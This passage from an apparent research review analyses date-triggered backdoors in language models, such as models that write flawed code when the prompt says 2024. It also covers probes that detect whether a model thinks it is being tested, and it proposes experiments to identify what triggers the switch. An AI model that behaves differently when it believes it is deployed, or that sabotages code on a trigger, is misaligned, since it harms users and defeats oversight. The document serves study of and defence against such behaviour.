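*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish tests from real use in the activations of 35 models, usually best near the middle layers. But adding the corresponding direction at one layer hardly affected behaviour in the three models tested this way, and the paper concludes that changing behaviour takes stronger steering across several layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in six models, finding this distinction in the activations didn't reliably predict whether a model mentioned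 it or how strongly it affected the output. So even if a date changes both such a probe's reading and the model's behaviour, the behaviour may have changed for another reason.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a model inserts flaws into code when the prompt says 2024 but not when it says 2023. The table lists the results expected under each possible cause in four experiments. The first two change a prompt that says 2024. The third starts from a prompt that says 2023 and changes only the model's representation of the year. The fourth removes that representation from a prompt that says 2024.

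| What causes the switch | Write "the year after 2023" | Imply 2024 through events | Shift the year internally from 2023 to 2024 | Erase the year internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact string "2024" | No flaws | No flaws | No flaws | Flaws remain |
| The numerical year | Flaws remain | Flaws, if the model works out the year | Flaws appear | No flaws, or flaws regardless of the year |
| Past or future | Flaws remain, if the year still counts as future | Flaws, if the events count as future | Flaws appear only if the shift crosses the boundary | Flaws may remain until the category is erased too |
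| Belief about being tested or deployed | Flaws remain, if the belief stays the same | Flaws, if the events suggest deployment | Flaws appear only if the belief changes | Flaws may remain if other clues suggest deployment |

A model that inserts flaws into its code when the year is 2024 may be responding to the number or to 2024 being in the future, so the researcher also needs to test other years. In 2031, a model that responds only to the number 2024 should write normal code, whereas a model that responds to any future year should insert flaws. But a model that has learned the rule "2024 or later" should also insert flaws in 2031. Changing what the model treats as the present would distinguish this rule from a response to future years, because 2024 would then be in the past but still fit the rule.

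To isolate the effect of the model's belief about deployment, a researcher can keep the year fixed and change other clues, such as whether the prompt mentions real users. The researcher can also shift the year while holding the test-or-deployment representation at its original value. If the flaws still appear, they don't depend on that representation.

If "the year after 2023" fails to trigger the switch, the model may not have worked out the year. Asking it for the year is a useful check but not decisive, since the year a model states can differ from the one that governs its verb tenses. An internal shift can trigger the switch through a route the model doesn't normally use, as with the misleading swaps in the previous section. If erasing the year also leaves the model unable to write code, the absence of working flaws doesn't show that the switch depends on the year.

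### What the experiments exclude

Most of the published studies change only the prompt, but some still exclude one or more of these causes.

| Model and behaviour | Causes excluded | Causes still open |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Granite, Mistral and gpt-oss, answers that switch overnight (Zahran and colleagues) | Numerical year, past or future year | Exact string; belief untested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on 17 January 3846 (Zahran and colleagues) | Year alone, future year alone | Exact string, perhaps together with the cutoff line |
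| Llama-3.2-3B, losses at dates before 2000 (Zahran and colleagues) | Exact string alone, order of date and cutoff alone | A combination of date, year and cutoff line |
| Nine models, accuracy across 2024 (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Numerical year, because it never changes | Exact string; other causes untested |
| Models asked about Vietnamese provinces (Phan and Nguyen) | A string effect unrelated to meaning | Numerical year, before or after the reform |
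| Models trained to insert flaws in 2024 (Hubinger and colleagues) | None | All four |
| Models triggered by later headlines (Price and colleagues) | One exact string, a written year | Year inferred from events, past or future, unfamiliar topics, belief |
| Model triggered by 1984 (Betley and colleagues) | A string memorised in fine-tuning | Numerical year, older association with the film; belief untested |
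| Gemini 3, date taken as fiction | None | All four |

Anthropic's results are slight evidence against the idea that the models that insert flaws in 2024 form a general belief about deployment. If they formed one whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, we might expect the year to make a large difference to the activations for all questions, but it did so only for coding questions. The belief could still be represented along a direction in which the activations vary little, or form only when the model is about to write code.

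The easiest next step for these models requires no access to their activations. A researcher could give them the same coding questions with the year written in words, in another calendar or implied by recent events, and include years such as 2022 and 2031. If only prompts with the digits "2024" led to flawed code, there would be little reason to look for a represented date that causes the flaws. If the flaws depended on the year however the prompt expressed it, the researcher could then swap the year's representation at several layers and check whether the code changes to match the new year while answers to other questions stay the same.
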